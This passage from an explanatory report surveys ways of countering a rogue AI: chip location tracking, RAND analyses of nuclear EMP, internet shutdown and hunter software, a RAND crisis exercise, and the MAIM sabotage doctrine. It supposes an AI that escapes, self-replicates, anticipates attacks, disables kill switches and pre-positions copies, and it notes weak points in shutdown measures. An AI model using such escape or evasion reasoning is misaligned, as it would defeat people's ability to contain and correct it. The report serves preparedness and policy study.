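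The technology is further along than the law. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking.

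On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date, and that only its newer chips support the attestation the tool relies on. Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, close enough to identify a country but often not a building.

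None of these measures would let anyone stop a chip, but Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the GPU could connect.

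## Emergency strikes on power, networks and data centres

Controls in new chips could not reach an AI that had already copied itself onto older hardware around the world. People often suggest drastic responses to that emergency, such as destroying the world's electronics or switching off the internet. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

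Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI programs that attack a rogue AI. He chose these options because they could conceivably work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He left out missile strikes on power stations and data centres because he doubted anyone could carry out enough of them. He assumes the AI threatens a catastrophe, so a government might accept enormous damage to stop it.

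### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a short, strong radio pulse towards the ground, where every wire acts as an aerial. The pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. A slower pulse follows and drives currents through long power lines, which can wreck the transformers in an electricity grid.

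In the best-known test of the effect, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse set off burglar alarms, damaged a telephone company's microwave link and put out some 300 streetlights, only a few percent of those in Honolulu. Radiation from the explosion later disabled several satellites.

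The test is a poor guide to what a pulse would do now. Modern chips are far more delicate than the electronics of 1962, and the field in Hawaii was only about a tenth of the maximum, but many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

A higher explosion reaches farther but produces a weaker field. The field on the ground reaches its maximum strength only if the warhead explodes less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The warheads could not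 all explode at once, because each explosion disturbs the air that the next pulse depends on, and nobody knows how long the wait between explosions would have to be. During that wait, an AI that noticed the first explosion could prepare for the others.

Data centres might survive an electromagnetic pulse better than most buildings. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so a one-centimetre conductor inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. The pulse would probably do more damage to the grid, but large data centres usually have diesel generators and fuel for a day or more. Hospitals, water companies and the people fighting the AI would lose the same grid. If the AI could recover from backups or had well-shielded robots, the attack might hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

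In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch. But other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike, and might fire back before anyone could explain. Vermeer thinks a global electromagnetic pulse is extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success. If people knew where the AI was running, he would rather cut the power to those data centres.

### Shutting down the internet

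An internet shutdown would leave the AI running, but it could stop its copies from spreading and working together. The internet has no main switch, because engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. It is a collection of separate networks, and Vermeer considers three ways to disconnect them.

Networks find one another through the border gateway protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government did this within its borders in January 2011 by ordering internet providers to disconnect, which cut off most of the country for five days. A global version would need the backbone companies to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States.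 Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically.

The American government would have more influence over the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Closing the root servers would have little effect at first, because other servers keep copies of their records, but after a day most lookups would probably fail and people would struggle to find websites. This shutdown would be the easiest to arrange but might be the least useful, because an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses.

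Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents, and a few exchanges, the buildings where networks connect, handle a disproportionate share of traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private lines that bypass the exchanges. He considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

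Even a slow connection might be enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. The table shows how long it would take to copy a one-terabyte model at different connection speeds.

| Remaining connection | Bits per second | Time to copy the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone link | 100 billion | 80 seconds |
| Fast office line | 1 billion | 2.2 hours |
| Satellite terminal | 100 million | 22 hours |
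| Dial-up modem | 56,000 | 4.5 years |

A 1,000-letter message would take less than a second to send on any of them. A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow the AI's spread, but existing copies could still agree on a plan.

The shutdown would also disrupt banks, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. The people trying to remove the AI would have to coordinate without the internet. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes and disappeared from the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the tools they normally used for repairs.

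It is unclear who could order a shutdown. A 1934 US law lets the president close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to turn off the internet. The law also does not bind foreign companies, and Vermeer's plans depend on the government somehow gaining control of those companies very quickly.

### Programs that hunt the AI

Vermeer also considers attacking the AI with software, because neither a shutdown nor a power cut deletes its files. He credits one type, digital vermin, to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. It would break into computers, copy itself and use up processing time on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. The other type, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

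In August 2003, someone released a simple hunter program, a worm called Welchia. It broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both had used. But Welchia searched for new computers so aggressively that it clogged networks, and administrators had to remove it too. Unlike Blaster, a runaway AI could also learn and fight back.

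Hunter/killer AI is in effect the software equivalent of a nanorobot defence swarm, and it faces the same guard's dilemma. Vermeer warns that restrictions strong enough to keep a hunter under human control might also make it lose to the runaway AI.

He would like digital vermin to have a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it. Even a well-hidden switch might stop working, because the vermin would have to change their own code to keep up with the AI. Any copy with a broken switch would survive an attempt to turn the others off. After enough changes, the surviving vermin might be impossible to stop.

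The software version has some advantages over the swarm. It needs no assemblers, and engineers could test it on isolated networks. The defenders could give a hunter whole data centres to run on, while the AI would have to steal computing power from one machine after another. This might make up for some of the restrictions. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, although he calls them highly speculative.

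He suggests combining the measures, with hunter AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a nuclear pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the measures can interfere with one another. The hunters need a network to reach infected computers, so an early shutdown would protect some copies of the AI from them. A pulse could destroy the equipment the hunters run on.

A government could release a hunter program without consulting anyone, but the program would break into computers in almost every country. It would look like a cyberattack to the computers' owners, and some governments might respond to it as one.

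Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing its escape is extremely important. His analysis, which he describes as preliminary, covers only what one country could do in a hurry. Many governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could do more, such as isolating infected networks and cutting power site by site.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

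All these measures assume that the government knows an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that tested what officials might do before they knew. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The participants played the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

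In the first half of the two-hour game, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of power and water systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

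The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

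If the AI's copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many by the end of a week-long investigation. The designers chose that length, and a real investigation might be shorter, or much longer, especially if the AI imitated a government's hackers. A measure that works only in the first few hours is therefore of little use if officials have to identify the attacker first.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, operators could reconnect an isolated data centre the next day, but nobody could undo a nuclear pulse. Wrongly suspecting China of the attack, or wrongly alarming it with the response, could start a nuclear war.

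The players also found that they lacked the means to carry out even modest plans. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, and doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown of privately built and operated machines. Some thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. They asked for a private channel to China and for communications that the AI could not have compromised. They disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect robots, since people might wreck equipment the country needed.

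A game of this kind can show what officials would want to do, but it can't test whether their response would work. Still, Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Data centre operators could then isolate a facility on suspicion, before the US government had decided who was responsible.

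### Sabotage before an AI escapes

An AI is much easier to attack before it escapes, because it runs in a few very large buildings that satellites can photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this vulnerability already gives great powers a way to restrain one another. If a state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the AI, or keep control and dominate them. Either fear would give them a reason to sabotage the project, and the state would hold back because it expected sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

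A state could start by spying on the developers' messages, and its hackers might then make GPUs fail more often or secretly spoil a training run. If that was not enough, the state could openly attack the software that runs a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres and power plants are near the top of this scale of escalation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Secretly tampering with training to make an AI less capable might instead make it less well aligned.

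MAIM depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. But a spy may learn that a company is training a model without learning how dangerous the model will be. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing their own research could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, the project would make two and a half years' worth of progress while a rival took three months to confirm its suspicions.

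An attack could also start a war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to rely on cyberattacks where possible and to build data centres far from cities. They support their claim that leaders might consider an attack with two Cold War examples: Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders who expect their rivals to hesitate again may not be deterred.

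The threat would weaken if developers could train powerful models with fewer chips or across many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say that most AI computing is still in large data centres, which are very hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and the largest projects could cost several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. If training becomes less centralised, they suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, which they admit is speculative.

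Their argument is more convincing about delay than about lasting safety. A damaged project can start again. Deterrence and an agreement on chips both restrain governments, but not an AI that has already escaped.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how large cloud services would cope with a military attack. That changed on 1 March, when Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

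Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. This was a common-cause failure, because the same war damaged zones that were separate enough to keep a fire from disabling both. The third zone kept running, but w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes Amazon as saying that some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two.

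Amazon said in September that most of the affected customers had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The physical damage lasted much longer. The Bahrain region went completely offline in April after a second zone failed (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). In September Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates.

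A strike can therefore destroy data permanently only if it hits every copy. Ordinary businesses moved their work during a war that many had not planned for, and an AI that expected an attack could place its copies beforehand. Running those copies might be harder than storing them. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. An AI would have to take over GPUs rather than the ordinary servers a bank can use, and the GPUs' owners might notice.

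In October Ukrainian drones began to hit Russian data centres. *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports damage to three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company. One was a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* says the attack knocked several parts of it offline. Days later, CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) reported another strike.

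These attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that large data centres are easy to damage. They are much weaker evidence on whether the threat of an attack would keep the peace, because all the countries involved were already at war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, not to stop a dangerous AI.

Owners may also respond by making their sites harder to hit. After the strikes, the Emirates began to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Protection against drones makes sense for a country in a war zone, but it would also protect any runaway AI using the computers inside.
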